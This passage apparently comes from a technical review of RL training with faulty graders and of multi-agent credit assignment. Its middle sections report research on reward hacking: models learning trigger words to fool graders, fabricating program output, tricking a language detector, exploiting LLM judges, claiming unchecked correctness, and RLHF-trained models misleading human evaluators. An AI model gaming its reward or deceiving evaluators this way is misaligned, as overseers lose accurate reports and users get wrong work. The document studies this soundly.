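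In a preliminary experiment, the researchers scored every flawed positive, a correct answer reached through faulty reasoning, as a failure. The model improved more slowly at first than with the ordinary reward, but ended up better at competition mathematics. A weak model produces few fully sound solutions, so a flawed positive may be the best example it has to learn from. Once the model can solve the problem properly, rewarding flawed positives only reinforces the faulty reasoning.

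Their method therefore changes how it treats flawed positives as the model improves. A sound solution earns 1, a wrong answer earns −1 and a flawed positive earns 0. The trainer then compares each run with the average of its group, as GRPO normally does. Here is how this works for two groups of eight runs, leaving out the division by the standard deviation:

| Runs in the group | Average reward | Sound run | Flawed run | Wrong run |
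|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 sound, 2 flawed, 5 wrong | −0.5 | +1.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| 5 sound, 2 flawed, 1 wrong | +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 |

Training reinforces flawed runs while wrong runs outnumber sound ones, and discourages flawed runs once most runs are sound. The ordinary reward would give the flawed runs +1.25 in the first group and still give them +0.25 in the second.

Qwen3-32B is too slow to check every run during training, so Ding and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model to do it. They rewarded this detector for recognising flawed solutions and penalised it for blaming a step far from the first real error, so a lucky guess that a solution was flawed earned less reward. Using the detector added less than 20% to training time.

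At nearly every checkpoint, models trained this way scored higher than the baseline on two years of a mathematics competition and on a set of graduate-level science questions. They also produced fewer flawed positives, and their answers did not get longer. The drop in flawed positives is slightly less convincing because Qwen3-32B both labelled the detector's training data and counted the flaws. However, the method also did better in a manual check, and the gains in correct answers don't depend on how Qwen3-32B rated the reasoning.

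The definition of a flawed run is questionable. A correct run counts as flawed if any step is invalid, which seems to include runs in which the model notices and fixes its own mistake. Ding and colleagues consider self-correction less desirable once a model can solve a problem directly. That is reasonable for school-style mathematics, but an agent doing long, messy work will make mistakes and needs to be good at catching them.

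### Guessing on multiple-choice questions

Flawed positives are especially easy to get on multiple-choice questions, since an agent that doesn't know the answer can still pick it. Suppose an agent reasons soundly on 40% of questions, always gets those right, and guesses at random on the rest. With four options, it guesses correctly on 0.6 × 0.25 = 15% of all questions, so 15 of every 55 rewards go to guesses.

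| Options | Chance that a guess is right | Share of rewards earned by guessing | Groups of eight guesses with at least one right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 43% | Over 99% |
| 4 | 25% | 27% | 90% |
| 10 | 10% | 13% | 57% |

The last column matters for questions the agent can't solve at all. With four options, nine in ten groups contain a lucky guess, and training reinforces whatever reasoning came before the guess.

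Agents don't always guess at random, though. Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, write the chance that faulty reasoning still leads to the right option as

$$(1-g)\,s + \frac{g}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of options and $g$ is the weight of pure guessing. The remaining term, $s$, is how strongly the agent favours the right option for other reasons, such as the wrong ones being obviously silly. If $g$ is 0.5 and $s$ is 0.8, the chance is 52.5% with four options and still 45% with ten. Keeping four options but making the wrong ones tempting enough to reduce $s$ to 0.2 would bring it down to 22.5%.

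Guo and colleagues cut the questions in a ten-option benchmark down to two options, trained models on them and tested the models on the ten-option version. Llama-3.1-8B scored 53.2% when the wrong option in training was the most tempting one for that model, 52.4% when it was picked at random, and 49.4% when it was the least tempting. Qwen2-7B scored 47.0%, 46.7% and 39.9% in the same conditions. Avoiding the least tempting options seems to matter much more than finding the most tempting ones.

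Training with all ten options gave still better scores, 58.6% and 50.1%. Some of this advantage probably comes from practising on the format of the test, because the models generally did best when training and test questions had the same number of options. The advantage is therefore not a clean measure of the harm done by guessing.

### A test suite with gaps

Gaps in a test suite are permanent, so a wrong program that passes once will pass every time. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) ran an experiment on how this affects training and registered the main predictions before collecting the data.

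The tasks came from MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises with about three tests each. A related project, MBPP+, provides about 105 automatically generated tests for each exercise. In the "leaky" version of the experiment, a program earned the reward by passing the original tests. In the "hardened" version, it had to pass the extra tests instead. Both versions used the same starting model, the same 250 training tasks, the same random seeds and the same amount of computation.

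Zhang first trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, with five runs of 400 steps for each test suite, and then repeated the experiment with models from two other families, deepseek-coder-1.3b-instruct and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. To measure what the models had learned, Zhang scored all of them with the extra tests on 292 tasks they had not trained on.

About 15% of the programs that earned a reward in the first family's leaky runs failed the extra tests. The extra tests also have faults and rejected some acceptable programs, so Zhang audited all 2,821 of these records under written rules. The audit confirmed that 47.57% contained wrong code, with a 95% interval of 36.4% to 60.5%. The share was 45% for the DeepSeek model and 63% for the Llama model, though Zhang checked the Llama programs least thoroughly.

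The gaps made training look more successful than it was. The leaky runs received 8.37 percentage points more reward than the hardened runs, but scored only 0.20 points lower on the held-out tasks. The one-sided 95% upper bound on that loss was 0.75 points, well below the 1.5 points Zhang had set in advance as the largest acceptable loss.

This is somewhat reassuring, but the experiment can't rule out a loss of 0.75 points. That would be a substantial part of the gain, since both versions of training improved the Qwen model by only 1.6 to 2.9 points on the held-out tasks.

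An average could also hide damage on particular tasks. On the 47 held-out tasks whose original tests had known gaps, the hardened Qwen runs finished 1.60 points ahead. But five tasks accounted for 60% of the difference, and the DeepSeek model showed the opposite pattern, so this is weak evidence of harm.

A check that took little compute predicted which tasks would be prone to false rewards. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the model and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. On the training tasks that this check flagged, 45.9% of the Qwen model's rewarded programs were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the tasks where it found no problem. Repairing the 18 worst test suites would remove about half of the false positives.

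### Old errors or new tricks?

In Zhang's interpretation, the leaky tests selected errors the models were already making rather than introducing new ones. The Qwen model's false positives made up 14.5% of rewarded programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, which is no clear increase. In nine of the 11 persistent sources of false positives Zhang identified, the wrong output was at least as common among the untrained models' accepted programs as among the trained models'.

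The 55 confirmed wrong programs from the largest source of false positives were all different. A model that had discovered a trick would probably have repeated it. A search for signs of deliberate cheating also found none.

The way GRPO compares runs helps to explain this. If a group contains a correct program and a wrong one that both pass, they get the same advantage, so GRPO does not favour the wrong one. But in 12–14% of the groups with at least one passing program, every passing program was a false positive, so GRPO reinforced only wrong code. Training therefore did give the models an incentive to make these errors more often, but they did not noticeably do so.

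To test whether 400 steps were too few, Zhang ran new 800-step training runs with the DeepSeek and Llama models, again registering the test in advance, and found no growth. The DeepSeek result is fairly strong evidence against growth. The Llama runs were noisier and had roughly a 63% chance of missing a four-point rise.

The experiment provides little evidence about larger models, and Zhang makes no claim beyond its scale. The models tested had 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and wrote short programs. A more capable model might work out which cases the tests leave out, or find a shortcut that passes on many tasks at once.

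### When random errors only slow training down

The theory of random grading errors also predicts a mild effect. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, summarise a verifier by

$$J = P(\text{accepted} \mid \text{right}) - P(\text{accepted} \mid \text{wrong})$$

A verifier that accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones has a $J$ of 0.6. If $p$ is the share of the agent's answers that are wrong, then under GRPO it changes at the rate

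$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where $\eta$ sets the speed of learning and $\sigma(p)$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything on the right except $J$ is positive, so $J$ alone decides the direction. If it is positive, wrong answers die out. If it is zero, the agent drifts without learning, and if it is negative, wrong answers take over. Rad and colleagues conclude that errors affect the rate of learning but not its "fate" as long as $J$ stays above zero. By their estimate, a verifier with a $J$ of 0.5 needs roughly twice as many training steps as a perfect one.

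Their experiments on Python tasks reproduced the change of direction at $J = 0$. But real training has a limited budget, so slower learning can still produce a worse model. Gupta and Joshi report that a model trained with no grader errors scored 20.8. With a $J$ of 0.3, it scored 16.0 when most of the errors were rejections of correct programs and 14.6 when most were acceptances of wrong ones.

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) report smaller losses. They trained Qwen3 8B on MBPP and sometimes reversed all the test results for a group of answers, with a fresh random draw each time. Reversing the results flips the sign of every advantage in the group, so if a share $q$ of groups is reversed, the average advantage is $(1-2q)$ times its normal size, or 60% of it when $q$ is 20%.

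The final score was within one percentage point of the score from error-free training when up to 20% of groups were reversed, about two points lower at 30%, and substantially lower at 40% and above. The intervals are wide, and at 20% they include a loss of 2.9 points, so the results don't establish a safe level of error.

Plesner and colleagues found that reversing the results of 10% of individual answers did more damage than reversing those of 10% of whole groups. The model's best score was 0.864 in the first case and 0.891 in the second, although they had only two runs with individual answers reversed. Reversing a whole group turns its ranking upside down, which is easier to average out than the changes in ranking that one reversed answer can cause.

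An agent can't learn to exploit any of these artificial errors, because they don't depend on what it writes. In another test, Plesner and colleagues replaced the unit tests with a small language model that predicted whether each test would pass. The policy's true score peaked early at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, while the judge's scores kept rising. With a larger judge, the true score reached 0.871. There was only one run with each judge, but in the first, the policy seems to have learned to exploit the judge's errors.

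### Errors that an agent can learn to trigger

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) built graders with known blind spots and used them to train two models on sums of decimal numbers. Each blind spot had a trigger. For example, one grader accepted any answer that contained the word "Certainly", even if it was wrong, and another did the same for "python".

With "Certainly", the model learned to open with that word and then do the sum more or less properly. With "python", it learned to write something resembling a program and make up the output. In one case it gave −33.05 when the answer was 79.637. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 64.3% for "Certainly" and 0.6% for "python", compared with 85.6% for a correct grader.

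Egashira and colleagues explain the difference with what they call conditional advantage. For a trigger $t$, it is

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y \in S_t} A^*(y)$$

where $S_t$ is the set of answers that contain the trigger and $A^*(y)$ is the advantage that a perfect grader would give answer $y$. A positive value means that answers with the trigger tend to be better than average. They then tried many three-token phrases as triggers and found that the result depended on this value and on how often the model used the phrase before training:

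| Trigger before training | Goes with better answers | Goes with worse answers |
|---|---|---|
| Common | Accuracy levels off too early | Accuracy collapses |
| Rare | The trigger spreads, then accuracy levels off | The trigger disappears, with little effect |

Accuracy levels off because almost every answer eventually contains the trigger and earns the reward, so the answers in each group differ too little in reward for the model to learn from them. Accuracy collapses when the habit that puts the trigger in its answers also replaces the skill the model needs.

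A grader's error rate at the start of training is a poor guide to what will happen later. Suppose a grader accepts every right answer and the 5% of wrong answers that contain its trigger, so its $J$ is 0.95, which looks excellent. If the agent learns to use the trigger in every answer, the grader accepts everything and $J$ falls to zero. Rad and colleagues allow for error rates that change during training, but you can't tell from a measurement taken before training that they will change.

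In one comparison, the grader that made fewer errors at the start did more harm. It accepted answers that were slightly off in one direction only, while the other grader accepted answers that were off by the same amount in either direction. The one-sided grader seems to have trained the model to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

Wrongly rejecting good answers is usually less dangerous than accepting bad ones, because an agent can learn to avoid whatever causes the rejection. When a grader rejected every correct answer written in English, Qwen3-1.7B learned to answer in Chinese. OLMo3-7B instead inserted repetitive English words that caused the language detector to misclassify its answers. Both models then learned arithmetic.

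Real graders also have blind spots like these artificial ones. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which a language-model judge tended to approve stock openings, and 94% of the policy's outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:". In another study, five of ten training runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly into empty answers. Retraining the judge on the tricks that had fooled it prevented these collapses, but a new search found other tricks that fooled the retrained judge 9–31% of the time.

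The leaky test suites also had permanent gaps but caused no collapse, probably because no single trick worked across the tasks. A wrong program that passes the tests for one exercise is useless for the next, and it earns no more than a correct program would. By contrast, writing "python" earned the reward on every sum, while doing the arithmetic initially earned it only about a fifth of the time. Training seems to go badly wrong when the agent can find a trick, use it widely and earn more from it than from doing the task.

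Greater capability can make a model more or less likely to exploit a faulty grader. Gupta and Joshi point out that a policy too weak to produce a trigger can't exploit it, which may be part of why small models look safe. But a model that already does the task well gains less from a trick. The evidence is narrow. Of the 46 studies in their review that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and none trained agents on long tasks with tools.

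In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, using a correct grader every tenth step was mostly enough to keep accuracy from levelling off early. Preventing the "python" collapse required a correct grader every second step, and even then the model usually kept using the trigger alongside proper reasoning.

### Claims that a grader can't check

Sometimes a grader can check one answer but not its opposite. For example, a test can confirm that a program has a bug if the agent supplies an input that makes it fail, but no set of tests can confirm that a program is correct. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) study a reward of $b$ for the unchecked claim "correct" and $r$ for a confirmed bug.

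On a program with a bug, the unchecked claim always earns $b$. Looking for the bug earns $pr$ on average, where $p$ is the chance that the agent finds a valid example. As a first approximation, training therefore favours looking for the bug only if

$$\frac{pr}{b} > 1$$

One model succeeded 73.5% of the time before training. If a confirmed bug earned the same reward as calling a program correct, the model would learn to call every program correct. The reward for a confirmed bug must be at least 1.36 times as large to make searching for bugs worthwhile.

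The next experiment compared a real checker with a lottery that rewarded bug reports at random, at the rate at which the model's reports were valid before training, so the average reward was the same at first. In logic puzzles that imitate the bug problem, with $pr/b$ at 0.95, all four models trained with the checker gave the dishonest answer more often at first, but then recovered and ended up honest on 68–85% of the relevant puzzles. All four trained with the lottery collapsed into giving the unchecked answer. Better work earned more reward under the checker but not under the lottery, so with the checker $p$ could rise fast enough for honesty to earn more than dishonesty.

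Even with the checker, none of three models recovered fully on harder puzzles at 0.92, though they stayed honest on 20–47% of puzzles while the lottery models' honesty fell to nearly zero. Rewarding bug reports far more heavily doesn't solve the problem either, since at a ratio of 3, two models trained on code called about half of all correct programs buggy.

### When people are the graders

People can be fooled in the same way. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people a few minutes to judge answers from a model before and after it was trained on human feedback. Training made the answers more convincing but not more accurate. People became about 24 percentage points more likely to accept a wrong answer about a long text, and about 18 points more likely to accept a wrong program.

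More recent work finds many errors in the material people prepare for graders, even when no persuasive model is involved. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit that found annotation errors in 62% of a sample of database questions, and an estimate that about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a widely used set of human judgements on mathematical steps, are wrong. Zhang's audit of code had the same problem. In an early check, 6 of 20 programs classified as genuinely wrong were not, and corrections to the rules eventually lowered the overall share classified that way from 69% to 48%.

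Stronger models may be able to help people with this, but they have trouble with mistakes like their own. In an exploratory test, Zhang asked DeepSeek-V4-Pro to tell correct programs from wrong ones that had passed the leaky tests. Given one program of each kind from a small model, it rated the correct one higher about 89% of the time, where chance is 50%. For programs it had written itself, the figure was 62%. DeepSeek's own programs may have been harder to judge, since the two sets differed in other ways and a second model did no better on them.

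## How is one agent's share of a team's result worked out?

A trainer works out one agent's share of a team's result by comparing that result with what the team would have achieved if the agent had acted differently or not at all. The difference is the agent's counterfactual credit. Methods vary in what they substitute for the agent's action and in whether the trainer runs the alternative or estimates its result.

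The most accurate of these methods give a careless draft negative credit even when the run succeeds. None can correct a grader's error, and most still credit an agent for success that depends on a teammate's repairs or an opponent's mistakes.

### The result without the agent

A difference reward is the team's result minus the result it would have had without the agent, or with a default action in place of the agent's own:

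$$D_i = R(a_i, a_{-i}) - R(c_i, a_{-i})$$

Here $a_i$ is what agent $i$ did, $a_{-i}$ is what everyone else did, and $c_i$ is the default. Wolpert and Tumer (2011), in *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox*, call one version the "wonderful life utility", after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees what the world would be like without him. The idea is about a decade older than the paper.

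The second term doesn't depend on what the agent did, so if the agent raises its difference reward by changing its action while the others act as before, the team's result rises by the same amount. Subtracting the term also removes much of the noise from other agents. In a network of 1,000 routers, overall performance depends mostly on the other 999, so a router that learned from overall performance would have trouble picking out the effect of its own choices.

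In Wolpert and Tumer's simulations, costs were up to 32% higher when each router sent its packets by the lowest-cost route than when routers learned from an approximate difference reward. Routers using the lowest-cost route ignored the costs they imposed on others, so this comparison doesn't show how much better a difference reward is than a shared one.

Wolpert and Tumer remove a router by deleting its traffic from the cost formula, without working out how the other routers would have reacted. Removing the writer is harder, because the checker would then get a blank page and the trainer would have to find out what the checker does with it. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, point out that difference rewards typically need a simulator, with a separate simulation for each agent, and that a sensible default action can be hard to choose.

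Suppose the checker succeeds 50% of the time without a draft. A careful draft then gets an average credit of 0.90 − 0.50 = +0.40, and a careless one gets 0.60 − 0.50 = +0.10. The careful draft correctly gets more credit, but the careless one still gets positive credit because the checker does better with it than with no draft.

Under Williams's rule this does no lasting harm, because the 0.50 acts as a baseline. The positive credit would matter if a developer trained the writer to imitate every draft with a positive score.

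### Comparing an action with the agent's usual behaviour

Foerster and colleagues avoid choosing a default by comparing the agent's action with the average of everything it might have done. Their method is called COMA, short for counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients. The advantage of agent $i$'s action is

$$A_i = Q(s, a) - \sum_{a'_i} \pi_i(a'_i \mid h_i)\, Q(s, (a'_i, a_{-i}))$$

where $h_i$ is what agent $i$ has seen and done so far. $Q$ comes from a critic, a network trained to predict the team's reward from the situation and everyone's actions. The sum goes through each action the agent could have taken, weighted by how often it would take it, while its teammates' actions stay fixed. As *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out, this baseline doesn't bias the update. An earlier version of the comparison appears in *Collectives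 for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* as the "aristocrat utility".

Foerster and colleagues tested COMA on battles in the video game StarCraft, where each agent controlled one unit and saw only a small area. COMA did significantly better than similar methods, and its best agents were competitive with controllers that could see everything.

For the writer, the choice of comparison changes the credit as follows:

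| The draft is compared with | Careful draft | Careless draft |
|---|---|---|
| A blank page | +0.40 | +0.10 |
| A careless draft | +0.30 | 0 |
| The writer's usual mix of drafts | +0.15 | −0.15 |

The careful draft is 0.30 ahead in every row. Only the comparison with the writer's usual mix makes careless work cost something.

COMA itself doesn't suit a writer and a checker very well. It needs a list of the actions an agent could have taken, which is short for a StarCraft unit but impossible to write out for every possible draft. It also keeps teammates' actions fixed, which makes sense only if everyone acts at once. The checker acts after reading the draft, so to compare a careless draft with a careful one, the trainer would have to apply the checker's corrections of the careless draft to a careful draft that doesn't contain those errors.

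### Dividing up the whole result

Difference rewards don't add up to the team's result. With a careless draft, the team succeeds 60% of the time, and removing the writer lowers that by 10 percentage points. If a careless draft succeeds only 20% of the time without the checker, removing the checker lowers it by 40 points. The two difference rewards total 50 points, which is less than the team's 60%.

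The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1951, divides the result exactly. Imagine that the agents join the team one at a time, and credit each with the improvement it makes on joining. An agent's Shapley value is its average improvement over all the orders in which they could join:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{o} \big[v(B_o \text{ with } i) - v(B_o)\big]$$

The sum runs over all $n!$ orders $o$ in which the $n$ agents could join. $B_o$ is the group that joins before agent $i$ in that order, and $v$ is what a group achieves alone. With two agents there are only two orders. Suppose a careful draft succeeds 90% of the time with or without the checker:

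| | Careful draft | Careless draft |
|---|---|---|
| Writer's improvement if it joins first | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Writer's improvement if it joins second | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Writer's Shapley value | 0.65 | 0.15 |
| Checker's Shapley value | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Total | 0.90 | 0.60 |

Unlike a shared reward, this pays the checker more when it has a careless draft to repair.

Half the weight in the writer's Shapley value is on how the draft would do without the checker, so the value can be higher for a careful draft even when the team's result is no better. If the checker improved until careless drafts also succeeded 90% of the time, the difference reward would be 0.40 for both kinds of draft, but the Shapley value would still be 0.65 for a careful draft and only 0.30 for a careless one.

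That helps a designer who wants a writer that can work alone, but it can hurt the team. If the writer sent rough notes that were useless alone but succeeded 95% of the time with this checker, the team would get its best result, yet the writer would earn only 0.225.

Shapley values also take a lot of computation. The number of possible groups doubles with each extra agent, so a team of ten has 1,024. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) introduces SHARP, a method for language-model teams in which a planner splits up a question and workers use tools to answer the parts. SHARP approximates the Shapley value with one removal per worker, masking that worker's contribution to a finished run and checking whether the team still gets the answer right. This measures only the improvement a worker makes by joining last, so it leaves out the part of the Shapley value that is higher for agents who can manage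 alone.

SHARP also rewards every agent for the team's success and for making valid tool calls. Its planner receives the average of the workers' credits, with negative ones counted as zero, so this part of the reward barely penalises the planner for delegating to a worker that makes the result worse.

With the same 8-billion-parameter model, SHARP averaged 32.6 on four benchmarks, compared with 30.8 for the strongest team trained on a shared reward and 27.9 for a single trained agent. The paper highlights a 14% gain over multi-agent methods, but the gain over the strongest of them is about 6%, and some of that may come from the reward for tool calls. The share of workers that harmed the result fell from 5.48% to 4.40%.

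### Running the team again from the same point

A team that communicates in text offers a more direct option, because the trainer can return to an earlier point and let the team continue from a different message. Chen and colleagues call their version of this C3. It works as follows:

1. The trainer records a run, including everything each agent read.
2. It returns to the point just before one agent wrote its message and samples several alternative messages from that agent.
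3. It inserts each alternative and lets the rest of the team finish, usually several times.
4. It compares each alternative's average reward with the average for the others.

If every alternative gets the same number of continuations, the credit for alternative $j$ out of $n$ is

$$\hat{A}_j = \hat{Q}_j - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{k \neq j} \hat{Q}_k$$

where $\hat{Q}_j$ is its average reward.

In a run where the checker repaired a careless draft and the team succeeded, the ordinary update gives the draft +0.25. C3 returns to the start and continues from that draft many times. The team succeeds in 60% of these continuations, compared with 75% for the alternatives, so C3 gives the draft −0.15, regardless of whether the original run succeeded.

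Chen and colleagues call this credit "exact", meaning right on average, but it can still be wrong in a particular comparison. With four continuations per draft, a careless draft would look better than a careful one about 6% of the time.

Even this guarantee requires the record to contain everything that affects the rest of the run, including tool results, stored memories and decisions about who acts next. If something random isn't recorded, the trainer can draw it again from the same odds, which adds noise. But the guarantee no longer holds if the outcome depends on something the trainer can neither restore nor redraw, such as a customer who has already read the agent's email.

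Chen and colleagues tested C3's accuracy on a team of two agents, in which one plans the solution to a mathematics problem and the other writes it. They ranked alternative plans using 16 new continuations of each, then checked how well C3 and other methods reproduced this reference ranking. C3 with four continuations had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the reference, where 1 would be perfect agreement. A critic trained on C3's own runs had a correlation of 0.29, and it still scored below C3 when trained on up to four times as many runs. Two reference rankings, each based on 16 continuations per plan, had a correlation of only 0.73 with each other, so C3 was close to the highest score this test could show.

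C3 also trained a better team. With answers limited to 512 tokens, the two agents scored 82.8% on the MATH500 benchmark, compared with 74.5% for a method that gives both agents the same score for each run and 69.3% for one that uses a critic. On two easier benchmarks, C3 and the shared-score method were nearly tied. With a limit of 2,048 tokens and a partly different set of benchmarks, C3 raised the starting model's average by 2.26 points, compared with 1.17 for the critic method. These averages come from only one trained model per method. The large gain on MATH500 may therefore depend on the short limit.

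Rerunning the team takes fewer messages than starting from scratch each time, because the trainer reuses everything before the changed message. For example, two plans with four solutions each require ten messages, while eight separate runs require 16. In the test with longer answers, C3 used 37% fewer training tokens than the critic method.

An agent's share of the result is harder to estimate in longer teams. Chen and colleagues split the continuations for each message into two halves and checked whether the halves ranked the alternatives in the same order. For the first message in a chain, the correlation was 0.64 with two agents, 0.15 with five and 0.01 with ten. It fell mainly because the first agent's choice of message made very little difference to the ten-agent team's result. The paper's variance figures imply that each alternative would need roughly 65 continuations, instead of four,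 for real differences between messages to account for half the variation in their scores.

Few methods so far assign credit to single messages. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* covers 84 works up to May 2026, and only one of them, C3, explicitly estimates counterfactual credit at that level.

### Removing one agent from a pair

*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* takes the simpler route of removing an agent. Its method, CCPO, trains a "thinker" that reasons about a problem and a "solver" that reads the reasoning and answers. The thinker's credit is

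$$\Delta = R_{\text{joint}} - R_{\text{solo}}$$

where $R_{\text{solo}}$ is the reward when the solver sees only the problem. A thinker whose reasoning makes no difference gets zero credit, even if the team succeeds, so it can't earn anything by free-riding. The reverse comparison isn't possible, because removing the solver would leave no answer. The solver therefore learns from a mixture of the joint and solo results.

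Because the solo run doesn't depend on what the thinker wrote, subtracting its result doesn't bias the thinker's update. Whether it reduces noise depends on how closely the solo result tracks the team's luck. For the writer, if luck in the two runs is unrelated, subtracting the result of one checker-only run would reduce the standard deviation of the push from 0.43 to 0.35. The ordinary baseline would reduce it to 0.20. A solo run is more useful when some problems are much harder than others, because it then tends to fail on the same problems as the team.

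Chen and colleagues object that removal measures the value of the agent's presence instead of its message. At any one point in the run, removal shifts the credit of every alternative by the same amount, so their order stays the same, as the blank-page row shows for the writer. The shift varies between points, so it can distort comparisons between agents. It matters less within one group of runs, and CCPO normalises credit before the update. Subtracting the average credit of 0.25 from the writer's +0.40 and +0.10 brings them back to +0.15 and −0.15.

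With GRPO, CCPO scored higher than the shared reward on MATH500 for all four models tested, by 1.0 to 2.2 points. On AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems, it raised one model's score from 25% to 35% but lowered another's from 57.5% to 45%. With a different training algorithm, a third model did worse on MATH500 with CCPO, at 84.4% compared with 87.0%. CCPO also used more computation than the shared reward because of its extra solver-only runs. These results suggest that working out credit by removing an agent can help, but the improvement is small and unreliable.

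### Predicting the reward in longer chains

Both C3 and CCPO need extra runs with real rewards, which is expensive if scoring a run takes a slow test or a human. Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *COSAC*, avoid this for agents that act in a fixed order. They fit a simple model to the rewards the trainer already has, in which each agent's action contributes a fixed amount:

$$\hat{f}(a) = \sum_k \hat{\varphi}_k(a_k)$$

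The trainer then has the later agents write new continuations and scores these with the fitted model instead of the real grader. Agent $k$'s credit has two parts:

$$\hat{A}_k = \underbrace{\hat{\varphi}_k(a_k) - \mathbb{E}[\hat{\varphi}_k]}_{\text{direct}} + \underbrace{\sum_{j>k}\big(\mathbb{E}[\hat{\varphi}_j \mid a_k] - \mathbb{E}[\hat{\varphi}_j]\big)}_{\text{indirect}}$$

All the averages take the earlier agents' actions as given. The direct part compares the agent's contribution with its usual one. The indirect part measures how the agent's action changes what later agents contribute. COMA leaves out this effect because it keeps teammates' actions fixed.

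Adding up separate contributions fails when actions matter only in combination. Deshmukh and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which two agents each pick one of four numbers and win if both are odd or both are even, so no number is good in itself. With a term added for each pair of numbers, the model could predict 64% of the variation in rewards, up from 18%, but the number of terms can grow very quickly in larger teams. Similarly, a checker's repair is valuable only if the draft needs one.

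COSAC did better relative to a shared reward in larger simulated teams. With two agents, its average shortfall from the best possible reward was 0.125, slightly worse than the 0.116 for a shared reward. With ten agents, its shortfall was 0.102, compared with 0.125 for a shared reward.

Deshmukh and colleagues also trained teams of four small language models on ten science questions, using a reward that depended on the team agreeing on the right answer. With COSAC, the shortfall over training was 17% lower than with the best competing method. On ten Python tasks it was 61% lower than with a shared reward, but this result was borderline (p = 0.051), and a single task accounted for 81% of the improvement in average reward. Without that task, the reduction was 24%. The two methods ended with the same reward in 22 of 30 comparisons, so COSAC's main benefit on these tasks was faster learning.

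In these experiments, C3 did worse than the shared reward, both in the simulated teams and on the science questions. The two papers compared methods under different limits, which may explain the apparent conflict with Chen and colleagues' results. In the simulated teams, Deshmukh and colleagues gave each method the same number of reward calls, and C3 used many of its calls to evaluate alternatives, which left it with fewer updates. Chen and colleagues gave every method eight runs per question, and C3's runs shared a beginning. C3 looks better when reward calls are plentiful, and COSAC looks better when they are scarce and a simple model can predict the reward.

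### Credit for other agents' errors

All these methods remove credit for what would have happened anyway, but an action still gets credit for a benefit that depends on someone else's mistake, because the mistake also happens in the alternative runs.

Suppose the grader misses some errors, so runs with careless drafts pass 95% of the time, including many with wrong results. Runs with careful drafts still pass 90% of the time. The average is 92.5%, so C3 gives careless drafts +0.025 and careful ones −0.025. Removing the writer to measure its share also favors careless drafts, which would earn +0.45, while careful ones would earn +0.40. As Chen and colleagues put it, C3 is exact "for the terminal reward it is given".

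An opponent's blunders have the same effect. In the earlier trap example, when opponents blunder 70% of the time, an agent that sets the trap in half its games gets a credit of +0.1 for setting the trap and −0.1 for playing soundly.

The trainer could instead finish the runs with a different opponent or teammate. Without the checker, careless drafts succeed 20% of the time and careful ones 90%, so they would get credits of −0.35 and +0.35. This is the right measure only if the writer might later work alone.

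### Tracing an effect through other agents

A trainer could keep the real teammates and still measure how much of an action's credit depends on their reactions. *Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2023) develops a way to do this. Its main example is a simulated hospital where an AI system recommends treatments for sepsis and a clinician can override it. After a failed treatment, an investigator might calculate that a different recommendation would probably have saved the patient. But that might be only because the clinician would have overridden it, not because it was a better treatment.

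To separate these possibilities, the method compares three versions of events. The first is what really happened. In the second, the AI system makes the alternative recommendation and the clinician responds to it. In the third, the AI system acts as it really did, but the clinician acts as if it had made the alternative recommendation. The difference in outcome between the first and third versions is the effect that comes through the clinician's actions.

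The AI system's effect through the clinician was often large. Triantafyllou and colleagues took failed treatments and looked for alternative actions that would have raised the chance of success by at least 0.8. Even when the clinician was fairly trusting, this effect was more than 0.75 for close to 40% of the AI system's alternative actions.

Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, split the whole effect of an action. Let $Y(x, r)$ be the expected result if the agent takes action $x$ and everyone acts afterwards as they would have after action $r$. In simplified notation, replacing the real action $a$ with $a'$ has the effect

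$$Y(a',a') - Y(a,a) = \underbrace{[Y(a,a') - Y(a,a)]}_{\text{through agents}} + \underbrace{[Y(a',a') - Y(a,a')]}_{\text{through the environment}}$$

In one simulated case, the clinician followed the AI system's advice to ventilate a patient, and the treatment failed. Giving drugs to raise the patient's blood pressure instead would have had an 82% chance of success. The method attributes 37.4 percentage points of this to how the clinician and the AI system would have acted afterwards, and 44.6 to the direct effect on the patient's condition.

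The method then divides the agents' part of the result between them by Shapley value. Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest that a clinician who couldn't have predicted the AI system's reactions might bear only 73.5% of the blame. That figure combines the effect on the patient with the clinician's own later actions.

The same split could flag a writer that relies on its checker. Start from a careless draft and replace it with a careful one, assuming that the checker passes careful drafts on unchanged. The chance of success rises from 0.60 to 0.90. If the checker had treated the careless draft as a careful one, it would have passed it on unrepaired, and the chance would have been 0.20. The split is therefore

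$$0.30 = (0.20 - 0.60) + (0.90 - 0.20) = -0.40 + 0.70$$

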